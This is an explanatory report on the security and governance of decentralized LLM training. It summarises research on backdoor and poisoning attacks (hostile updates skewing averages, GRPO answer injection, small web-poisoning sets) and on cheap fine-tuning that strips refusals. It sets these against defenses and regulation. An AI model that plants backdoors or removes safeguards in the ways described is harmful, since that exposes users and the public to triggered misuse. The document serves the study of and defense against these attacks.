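Deposits do little to deter a contributor who is willing to pay to damage the model. Researchers call deliberate corruption of a model's training "poisoning", and it can take two forms. Sabotage ruins the training run, and anyone watching the model's loss will notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. The model then does what the attacker chose, such as answering a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

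In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from sabotage by training a model with 0.6 billion parameters on a network where a quarter of the machines holding each part of the model were hostile, though only some attacked at a time. In the worst case, the final loss was 11.76 instead of 3.82, about what the model would score by guessing every token at random. The organizers would notice damage this severe before releasing the model. They could return to an earlier checkpoint, as Prime Intellect did when INTELLECT-1 became unstable, so they would mainly lose time and computing power. Repeated attacks could still exhaust a small project's budget.

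### Averaging with an attacker in the group

Most decentralized runs combine contributors' updates by averaging them. Suppose five contributors each propose a change to one weight. Four honest ones propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker proposes −96:

mean = (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 96) ÷ 5 = −18.4

median = 1.0

The attacker has moved the mean far in the wrong direction, and a larger number would move it further. The median, the middle value when the proposals are sorted, hasn't changed. Long cites a proof that no simple weighted average can withstand such an attacker, because nothing limits the size of a hostile update. Methods that can, such as the median, are called robust averaging methods.

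Clipping is a protection that needs less computation and limits the size of each update. With a limit of 2, the attacker's −96 becomes −2 and the mean becomes 0.4, which is too small but in the right direction. The limit is hard to choose in advance because the normal size of an update changes during training. Covenant AI's system avoided this problem by scaling each update relative to the median update size in that round. In the example, the median size is 1, so the attacker's update shrinks to −1 and the mean is about 0.6.

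Covenant AI's scoring system, Gauntlet, gradually lowers the rating of a contributor who sends bad updates, but *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* points out that one enormous update could disrupt the model before the rating falls. Gauntlet therefore also gives every update the same size. This greatly reduced the effect of hostile contributors, and did no harm in a simulation where everyone cooperated. The paper acknowledges that the scoring may fail to detect some malicious contributors.

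Robust averaging needs an honest majority. If three of the five contributors propose −96, the median is −96. Dolatabadi and colleagues list eight earlier studies of such methods, which assumed that between 19% and 47% of machines were hostile. Long cites a guarantee with a stricter limit for networks without a central server, which holds only if no more than 9.09% of contributors, or one in eleven, are hostile. A typical round of Covenant-72B combined about 17 updates, so the guarantee would cover only one attacker per round.

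In a permissionless run, one person could supply a hostile majority. In a typical Covenant-72B round, that would take nine machines, which would cost about $11,000 a day to rent. A government or a large competitor could afford that, but the validator would still have to rate all nine updates highly enough to use them.

### Small changes that add up

The guarantees for robust averaging concern whether the model still learns its task. They don't rule out a backdoor, which an attacker can build from many small changes. If four honest contributors propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, a fifth can set the median anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 without standing out. If the right value is 1.0, an attacker who proposes 0.9 every round causes an error of only 0.1 each time, but this could add up to 10 after 100 rounds.

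Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) used this weakness for a benign purpose in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*. They hid a statistical signal, or watermark, in some of the training text so that organizations that fine-tune a model together could recognize the model later if someone misused it. A strong form of robust averaging removed the existing watermarks they tested, at least when honest contributors trained on ordinary human writing.

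They then adjusted the updates to resemble honest ones, and the signal survived. The odds of seeing such a strong signal by chance were about 5 in 100 billion when 13.3% of the data carried the watermark, and about 2 in 100 when 3.3% did. A harmful behavior may be harder to plant than a watermark, but an attacker could use the same approach. Huang and colleagues also note that many of the strongest averaging methods need too much computation to deliver their guarantees on a language model, so a project may have to settle for weaker protection.

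### When each contributor holds only part of the model

Robust averaging works because several contributors compute updates to the same set of weights. In a split model like Pluralis-8B, no two machines do the same calculation on the same text, so there are no comparable results to take a median of. A bad result also corrupts the output of every machine after it, which can make honest machines appear to be the source of the error.

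Robust averaging can still protect one step of this kind of training, when machines that hold copies of the same part of the model average their weights. But Pluralis-8B, by Avraham and colleagues, describes an ordinary weighted average at this step, which a single extreme value can skew. Pluralis's check for unmodified software offered some protection, but someone who controls a machine may be able to fool it.

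The share of hostile machines matters separately for each part of the model. At full capacity, each middle part of Pluralis-8B would have had about 12 contributed machines and four of Pluralis's own. Nine hostile machines would be 15% of the 60 contributed machines, but if they all held the same middle part, they would be a majority of the roughly 16 machines there. Pluralis made this less likely by deciding which part each newcomer received.

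Duplicating every calculation would catch bad results but halve the speed of training. Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis instead place trusted verifiers between the parts. Each verifier keeps a running average of the results it normally receives, flags any machine whose results differ too much from that average, and removes machines that it flags repeatedly.

With this system, the worst sabotage in the main experiment barely raised the loss. In another test, which used a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 machines, the verifiers caught 69% of the hostile machines, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Some attacks on the corrections sent back through the model escaped detection, but they did much less damage, leaving the loss between 3.89 and 3.99.

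These results require that fewer than half the machines holding each part are hostile and that honest participants hold the first and last parts. The verifiers also need an initial period without attackers to establish what normal results look like. In practice, a trusted organizer would probably have to ensure these conditions, so the defense restores some of the central control that splitting the model could otherwise remove. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed the defense to prevent disruption, and they leave backdoors as an open problem.

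### Experiments with backdoors and other hidden behavior

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in a 1-billion-parameter model that was split into four parts and fine-tuned on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second part and never saw the model's input or output text. The model responded safely to 80% of dangerous requests without the attack, but to only 6% with the attack and the trigger word.

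The loss on new financial text barely changed, so training would have appeared to be going well by the usual check. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defense designed to detect the attack. They also gave each part to a single machine, so no honest copies could dilute the attacker's changes. Pluralis-8B had many copies of each part, and the attack might have worked less well there.

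In reinforcement learning, an attacker may need to submit nothing but text. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. For each answer,

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the other two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of +1, and every token in it gets the same credit. When different contributors write the answers, one of them can submit a correct solution with something unwanted in the middle, and the other models learn the unwanted part along with the solution.

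Three honest contributors and one hostile one trained models together, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 iterations, one attack made the honest contributors' models insert a meaningless phrase into almost every answer. A second attack made them give a false sum in about 90% of cases, and in just over half of cases a third made them load software that an attacker could control. A fourth more than doubled the length of their answers, which would make the finished model expensive to run. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters.

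Blagoev and colleagues tried two defenses. In one, each participant checked whether its own copy of the model could plausibly have written every token it received. This stopped the phrase and the software, but the false sum was plausible enough to pass. In the other, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judged each answer. This also stopped the phrase and the software, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum. But the judge accepted only 75% of a set of good solutions, so it could discard a lot of honest work.

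Neither defense stopped the long answers, because the model had written them itself and they were correct. A limit on length could help. The experiments didn't include attackers who adapt to the defenses.

INTELLECT-2 might be open to a similar attack, because its contributors also generated answers and could get around Prime Intellect's check on generated text.

A backdoor can also spread through honest participants. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had 16 participants fine-tune a shared model without a central server by exchanging adapters (small add-ons to the model's weights) with their neighbors. One attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing a trigger. The honest models showed little sign of the backdoor for the first twelve rounds. It then spread quickly, and the worst-affected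 honest model refused up to 78% of requests with the trigger. A project that tested only in the early rounds would have missed the backdoor.

Their defense, CHORUS, has the neighbors test each adapter and vote on whether to reject it. A second test checks the adapter for a memorized refusal. In the main experiment, the tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's updates when used separately, but none when used together. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The result is encouraging, but CHORUS tests specifically for refusals and requires most of each participant's neighbors to be honest. Detecting a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests would probably require a different test.

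| Experiment | Model and training | Hostile share | Result without a defense | Result with a defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | 0.6 billion parameters, pre-training of a split model | 25% of the machines holding each part | Loss of up to 11.76, compared with 3.82 normally | Loss of 3.81 for the attack that had caused 11.76 |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 1 billion, fine-tuning of a split model | One of four machines | Unsafe answers to 94% of dangerous requests with the trigger | No detection method tested; over 60% after safety training |
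| Blagoev and colleagues | 1.5 billion, reinforcement learning | One of four participants | Success in about 50% to 100% of answers, depending on the behavior | Phrase and software stopped; false sum partly; long answers not at all |
| Biswas and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion, fine-tuning with adapters | One of 16 participants | Success averaging 48% to 63% among the attacker's neighbors | At most 2.2% |

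The three experiments with hidden behavior all took place after pre-training, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. They show that the danger is real, but they can't establish how often an attack would succeed on a run like Covenant-72B, where each contributor's update is combined with about 16 others.

### Poisoned web pages and hostile employees

Companies that train alone are vulnerable too, because they take much of their training data from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many harmful documents an attacker would need. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger.

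Poisoning a model took 250 documents at every size, while 100 were not enough. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. They made the models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, but Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey dangerous requests after a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

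Almost anyone can publish 250 web pages, but getting a company to train on them is harder. Covenant-72B also trained mostly on web text, so it faced the same risk before any contributor joined.

A hostile contributor wouldn't have to rely on someone collecting the pages. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and one Covenant-72B contributor processed about 28 times as many in a single round. One round might still not be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues scattered the documents throughout training, and they suspect that a model has to learn from them in several separate steps. Other contributors' updates would also dilute the effect, and the study included no model as large as 72 billion parameters.

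Centralized training has a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO uses no preference ratings from outsiders when one developer runs it on trusted machines. An attacker therefore has no such ratings to corrupt. Blagoev and colleagues showed that sharing the work of writing answers creates a new opportunity for attack.

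A hostile employee could do more damage than any outside contributor. Someone with enough access to a company's training system could alter the data, code or weights directly, and robust averaging would not help if every machine ran the same altered code. Good access controls and review by colleagues can make this harder. Decentralized projects need the same precautions because they have insiders too. For example, Covenant AI's staff prepared the data for every contributor. Opening a run to strangers therefore adds to the existing risks from employees and web pages.

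### After someone finds the backdoor

A company that learns what the trigger is can search its data for it, return to a checkpoint from before the poisoned text, and train again. If it has kept the weights private, it can also replace the model on its own servers. These steps depend on good records and on somebody finding the trigger, which may be the hardest part. Continuing to train on clean data takes less compute than starting again, but Souly and colleagues found that it weakened one of their backdoors only slowly.

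The organizers of a shared run can take some of the same steps. If someone had kept Covenant-72B's updates, investigators could recalculate the model without the attacker's. But honest contributors would have based their later updates on the poisoned weights, so the recalculated model might still contain part of the backdoor. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the attack would be safer. If the attack happened halfway through, repeating the second half would cost roughly $780,000 in machine rental, and the organizers would have to persuade contributors to redo the work.

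Tracing the attacker would be harder in Pluralis-8B. The machines that calculated the averages received only 5% of each copy's weights at a time, once every 20 steps, so even complete records would only partly show how each copy had changed. But Pluralis could return to one of its frequent checkpoints and expel every machine belonging to an attacker's account.

Expelling an account is a weaker sanction than dismissing an employee. A company knows the employee's real name, can cut off all access and can go to the police. In a permissionless run, the attacker can rent another machine and return under a new name, and mainly risks losing a deposit and a good rating. A company has no such advantage over a stranger who poisons a web page. It may never learn who wrote the page, and the author can publish another before the company next collects data.

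## Can safety training and safeguards work without a central developer?

A model can be dangerous even if nobody attacks its training, because ordinary web text includes information about weapons, hacking and fraud. Developers can remove some of that text before training, teach the trained model to refuse harmful requests, and check requests and answers while people use it. A company that keeps its weights private can do all of this itself. In a shared training run, different people may be responsible for different measures, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo them.

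### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about a subject before training keeps a model ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Most of the text came from DCLM, the web collection that Covenant AI also used for Covenant-72B.

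The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for listed words such as "pathogen". More than 91% of the documents contained too few of these words to need review and went straight into the training data. A small language model then classified the rest. The strictest version skipped this stage and dropped every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. Even with the second stage, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

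O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, which scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

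The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly weakened the safeguards added after training, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

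Ten thousand training steps still cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons might be harder to assemble. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the text would have to be.

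In some fields, data removed from training is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process proteins instead of words. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins, which came from a public database, restored almost all of the lost performance for $80 or less.

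Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could therefore find much of what the filter removed. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests or writing abuse, which doesn't require specialist documents.

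### Making the knowledge harder to restore

Two newer methods go further than removing whole documents. In the first, described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, so that a useful article could stay in the data without its few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

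In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights in the opposite direction. They then counted how many tokens of medical text the model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. A model with 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

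That is a 20-fold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, not whether it can answer questions. The advantage over filtering grew with model size in their experiments, but nobody has shown that this continues for models as large as Covenant-72B.

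### Could a shared run use a filter?

The coordinator has to choose a filter before training, because nobody can cleanly remove a document's influence afterward. Covenant AI was well placed to filter the text, since it prepared the data for every contributor, but Lidin and colleagues report no filtering for dangerous subjects.

Filtering Covenant-72B's training text might have cost about $23,000, less than 1% of the estimated $2.6 million in machine rental for the run. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter for about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which comes to about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour, and Covenant-72B used twice as much text. Covenant AI could also have removed individual tokens before handing out the text, although contributors' software would have needed a small change to skip the gaps.

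Contributors would then have to train on the filtered text, and a validator like Covenant AI's could miss someone who added a few forbidden documents. Enforcement would be even harder in a contest like Teutonic's, where validators judge only the finished models.

However, a contributor who wanted the knowledge for private use wouldn't need to secretly add forbidden text to the run. A Covenant-72B contributor could copy the weights and fine-tune them on the machine they use for the run. At the run's usual speed, training on 305 million tokens would take less than nine hours and cost about $430. Doing that secretly within the run would make more sense for someone who wanted every user of the model to have the knowledge.

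Glarou and Jaggi's method would be awkward in a permissionless run. Contributors would need the dangerous documents to train against them, so the coordinator would be giving strangers the text needed to undo the protection. Some contributors would probably also skip these training steps, because the steps slightly worsen general text prediction and the validator rewards good prediction. The coordinator could instead run the steps on its own machines.

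### What safety training did Covenant-72B get?

Covenant AI itself fine-tuned Covenant-72B in two stages. The first stage used conversations of up to 4,096 tokens. The second allowed 8,192 tokens and mixed in 20% ordinary web text so that the model wouldn't lose what it had already learned.

Lidin and colleagues list the data as public collections of conversations and instructions, plus material on chat, code, mathematics, science, competitive programming and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts through software tools). The list has no safety category. The public collections may have included some refusals, so the chat model might still refuse some requests. But nothing in the list suggests that Covenant AI tried to teach it to refuse, and the model's download page, Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat*, describes only general instruction training.

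The fine-tuning made the model better at following instructions. The chat version scored 64.7% on a test of whether models follow them exactly, compared with 40.7% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. This helps ordinary users, but it would also help malicious ones if the model rarely refused.

Because the checkpoints were public, other people could fine-tune them without asking Covenant AI. TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* reports that a second Bittensor team, Gradients, did so with no private agreement or central oversight. The article calls part of this work "alignment", but the results it lists cover conversation, instructions and early reasoning, not refusals. Gradients could have added safety training that Covenant AI had left out, or removed any that existed.

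Some organizers don't want their models to refuse much. Nous Research, which trained Consilience, argued in its 2024 technical report on the Hermes 3 chat models that decisions about what is appropriate belong in the system around a model rather than in the model. That position makes sense for a company that runs such a system, but it leaves little protection if people download the weights and run them without one.

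### How easily can someone remove the refusals?

Safety fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that this training often acts as a "wrapper" around existing abilities. Further fine-tuning can remove this wrapper.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps, and often fewer. Their attack used about 33,000 tokens per step, so 300 steps would take about 10 million tokens. One contributor's machine could process those tokens for less than $17 at Covenant-72B's speed and rental prices. A model of that size might need more steps, but even ten times as many would cost less than $200.

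Combining defenses helps against some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues added "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, to their filtered models. These models were better at resisting prompts that contained the missing information. But none of the defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

The choice of filter can also affect later safety training. Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. Models trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A coordinator who chooses a cruder filter, removing whole documents rather than tokens,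 could therefore make safety training harder for whoever does the fine-tuning.

Contributors to a shared run can also bypass safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small group of weights, which the developer can delete before release. A company could keep the complete model for trusted users and give everyone else the reduced one, but in a run like Covenant-72B, every contributor would already have the complete model. A contributor can also keep the last checkpoint from before safety training, and so never has to remove the refusals that training adds.

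### Filters and bans while the model is running

A company that runs its own model can screen requests and answers with separate programs, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. These checks don't depend on the model refusing, and the company can improve them without retraining the model. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found cheap ways to get past even the leading companies' filters, but the company can see many of these attempts and respond to them.

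Each company that hosts an open-weight model decides for itself what filters to use, if any. A large host may screen requests carefully to protect its reputation or comply with the law. Someone who runs the model at home can delete the screening program or never install it. A ban from one host also doesn't stop a user from going to another.

In a network that splits a model among its participants, those with the first part receive the users' text and could screen it, and those with the last part could screen the answers. The participants in between see only intermediate numbers, which are much harder to interpret. Every copy of the first or last part would need a filter, since users could otherwise look for a copy without one.

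Bans could be harder to enforce. In Long's design, contributors earn credentials that let them use the model, and they can transfer these to others. A banned user could buy credentials from someone else unless the network checked the identity of every buyer, which many supporters of open networks would oppose.

### How an unextractable model works

Splitting a model doesn't by itself prevent theft of its weights, because a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every part. The Pluralis Research paper *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes changing the parts regularly so that those collected at different times don't fit together.

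Suppose the first part of a model multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. The network doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later it triples the first number and divides the second by 3, giving 36 and about 0.83, and the product is again 30. If a thief saved the first part before this last change and the second part after it, the stolen model would combine 12 with 0.83 and multiply its input by 10 instead of 30.

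A real model uses large grids of numbers called matrices. If V is the last matrix of one part and U is the first matrix of the next, the two machines choose a random matrix T and make the changes

V → V × T and U → T⁻¹ × U,

where T⁻¹ is the matrix that reverses T. The two cancel out when data passes through both parts, so the model as a whole behaves as before. The machines then delete T. To combine parts from different times, a thief would need to reconstruct all the random matrices used in between. Newcomers have to wait for two changes before joining, so nobody can leave one part and immediately pick up a matching neighbor.

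The design relies on an attacker controlling only a small share of the machines. Suppose a model has 16 parts with 20 copies of each, and an attacker supplies 0.1% of the available machines. If the network reassigned machines at random 1,000 times, the attacker would almost certainly hold each part at some point. Because the weights keep changing, however, the attacker must get all 16 parts within three consecutive changes. By Long and colleagues' formula, the chance of this is less than one in a quadrillion. If the attacker supplies 1% of the machines, the chance rises to about 0.3%. The network could reduce it by keeping each participant in the same part of the model.

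### Tests and weak points

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two existing models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and the changes hardly affected the models' text prediction. At lower numerical precision, rounding errors built up and eventually ruined the models, but keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk solved this. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an older language model, in three sizes and got almost the same results with and without the changes. This worked with a particular optimizer, and some other designs would need adjusting.

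The changes added little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, the model took about 3% longer to respond and needed 10% more memory. The changes also made training take 1.6% longer.

To test the protection, Long and colleagues combined mismatched parts of a 1-billion-parameter model. The combined model predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Repairing it by fine-tuning took at least 60% of the computation needed to train an equivalent model from scratch. If the same proportion held for Covenant-72B, a thief would have to spend about $1.6 million, which would deter most individuals but not a government or a large company.

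All of these tests ran on single machines, not on a real network with hostile participants. Long and colleagues also identify an attack that could reveal the missing matrices if someone sent the same input through the model at two different times. They consider it impractical and easy to prevent, but no independent group appears to have tested these claims on a working network.

The design also has weaknesses outside the mathematics. Someone has to run the system that assigns machines, as Pluralis did for Pluralis-8B, and a dishonest operator could give itself a copy of every part at once. In the example with 16 parts, 16 participants who each held a different part could also save their weights at the same moment and assemble the model together. They would be only 5% of the 320 active machines, so an honest majority wouldn't prevent it. A court that could identify these participants might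 use the same method to get a copy for testing.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and keep public records of its behavior. These suggestions are sensible, but the mathematics doesn't force participants to follow them.

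The table compares such a network with the two usual ways of offering a model.

| | Company service | Open weights | Unextractable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to filter from the training data? | The company | Whoever prepares the data | Whoever prepares the data, but contributors have to use it |
| Who can add safety training later? | The company | Anyone, on their own copy | Participants, under the network's rules |
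| Who can screen requests and ban users? | The company | Each host, for its own service | Participants with the first and last parts, if they cooperate |
| Who can remove the safeguards? | The company, or someone who steals the weights | Anyone with suitable data and a modest budget | A large enough group of participants, or possibly a hostile few |
| Who gets a correction? | Every user | Only users who install the new version | Every user, once participants adopt it |
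| Who can examine all the weights? | The company and anyone it invites | Anyone | Nobody, unless holders of every part cooperate |

### Would every change need collective consent?

Long sees an advantage in a network from which nobody can extract the model's weights. One person with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards in private, but in such a network many participants would have to agree to the change. Long expects this to prevent most malicious fine-tuning. The argument is strong if the weights do stay in the network, because the cheap attacks described above all require a copy of the model. Refusals and data filters should then last much longer.

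The argument has gaps, however. A hostile participant may be able to change the model without anyone's agreement, as Ersoy and colleagues did when they planted a backdoor from one of four parts. Customers might also be able to alter the model's behavior without changing the shared weights. Long mentions that the volunteer network Petals lets people train small add-ons that do this. If an unextractable network offered the same feature, a user could train an add-on that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Banning add-ons would close this gap, but it would also prevent a hospital or a law firm from adapting the model to its work.

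A rule that makes harmful changes difficult also delays necessary corrections. Suppose researchers discover that a model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and the network requires two-thirds of all voting power to approve a change. Owners with 25% of the votes oppose the correction because they expect stricter refusals to drive customers away, and owners with another 15% don't vote. The correction fails with 60% in favor. A company's managers might have the same financial motive to do nothing, but a regulator could order them to act.

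The network could let one-third of the votes add a safeguard but require two-thirds to remove one. The correction in the example would then pass easily, but a third of the votes could also block lawful uses that the majority wanted, such as answering questions about a banned political party. Alternatively, the network could let a small safety team impose temporary restrictions. This would be faster than a vote but would bring back some of the central control that the network was meant to avoid.

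Participants would have to agree on such a rule before training begins, because once the model earns money, owners who would lose income from a stricter rule could vote to block it.

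## Is one accountable developer worth the concentration of power?

A regulator could order a company to make a safety correction that the members of a shared network could vote down. The view that AI is safer in the hands of a few large companies combines three separate claims: that rules are easier to enforce on a few developers, that the rules themselves are better, and that serious harm is less likely. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two.

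### Are rules easier to enforce on a few developers?

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but training also takes physical chips, which governments can find, count and withhold. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues base their case for regulating computing power on this difference. One company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the data center chip design market. The paper argues that regulating only finished models would not be enough, because running one copy takes little computing power and nobody could find every copy of a stolen or published model.

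This is an argument for overseeing computing power, not for having a single developer. The 19 authors, several of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which policies would be desirable. They warn that central control over computing could help governments suppress dissent and help companies use the state's power for their own ends. One of their more speculative ideas would give several parties a veto over the largest training runs, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorized person to unlock them. Any of these parties could stop a reckless developer, but could also block useful research.

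An episode in June 2026 supports the claim about enforcement. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that US officials had ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No order to Covenant AI could have had a similar effect on Covenant-72B, because anyone can download it.

This advantage may shrink. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published on Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover small startups. If a government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Ball adds that if data centers had to identify only their largest customers, evaders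 would know exactly how far to split their training runs. He fears that attempts to control AI development would drive much of it out of sight, as in the war on drugs.

Lynette Bye, writing in Transformer, is less worried. Building many small data centers in secret would still cost millions or billions of dollars, and laying the cables between them would be easy to see. Cloud companies could also share information to catch a customer who divides a run among them. Bye cautions that reinforcement learning needs less communication, so it could reduce the need for large sites and new cables. Her argument also depends on concentration, since authorities can watch the owners of enough computing power only because there are about a dozen of them.

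For now, a few large developers are easier to regulate, at least when they keep their weights private. Sastry and colleagues expect a few developers to keep building the most capable models as long as more computing power produces better ones.

### Can a government discipline a company it depends on?

The power to enforce rules against a developer is of little use if the government depends too heavily on that developer to exercise it. On June 10, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described federal agencies clamoring for Anthropic's tools after the White House's attempt to ban those tools had suffered a setback. Two weeks later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the restrictions had reached the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and helps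 defend government networks. Restraining the company had therefore also deprived the government of a tool that its own agency was using.

The Pentagon had more freedom to act. It had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the September 25 ruling a victory for the Pentagon and President Trump. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges found "ample support" for the label, with one dissenting. Two weeks earlier, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had reported that the department was already preparing to switch.

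The Pentagon could plan that move because other companies also sell advanced models. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the department would have had to keep a supplier it distrusted or do without the best AI. Each model can have one accountable developer even when several companies build models, and a government with several suppliers can more easily hold each of them to account.

These disputes are weaker evidence about safety regulation, because the Pentagon was choosing a supplier and its label doesn't require a company to test or correct a model. A government could also use its power as a customer to demand that a company weaken a safeguard.

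### Do a few large companies lead to better rules?

A regulator that works closely with a few developers can learn a lot about how they train and test models, and might write better rules as a result. But it might also come to depend on them for its knowledge. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when interest groups steer regulation to their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to advanced AI. Policymakers who recognize how little they know turn for advice to companies that have a stake in the answer.

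*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. A company's engineers could sincerely recommend the tests they already run, which a smaller competitor might not be able to afford. If the tests cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. California's SB 53 avoids some of this problem by placing its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues.

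Groups other than AI companies could also capture a central regulator. The same work lists universities, health care, finance, law and the media among the groups whose incomes AI threatens, and they might try to use the regulator to protect themselves. The resulting rules could be lax about catastrophic risks but strict about chatbots that give legal advice.

This reasoning gives grounds to expect capture in AI, but it doesn't show that capture produced any existing law. One warning sign is that the companies in the White House agreement will choose their own auditors. Decentralized projects wouldn't necessarily be better, because their token holders also have money at stake and can lobby.

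### Would a single project be safer?

Some proposals would have a single project develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

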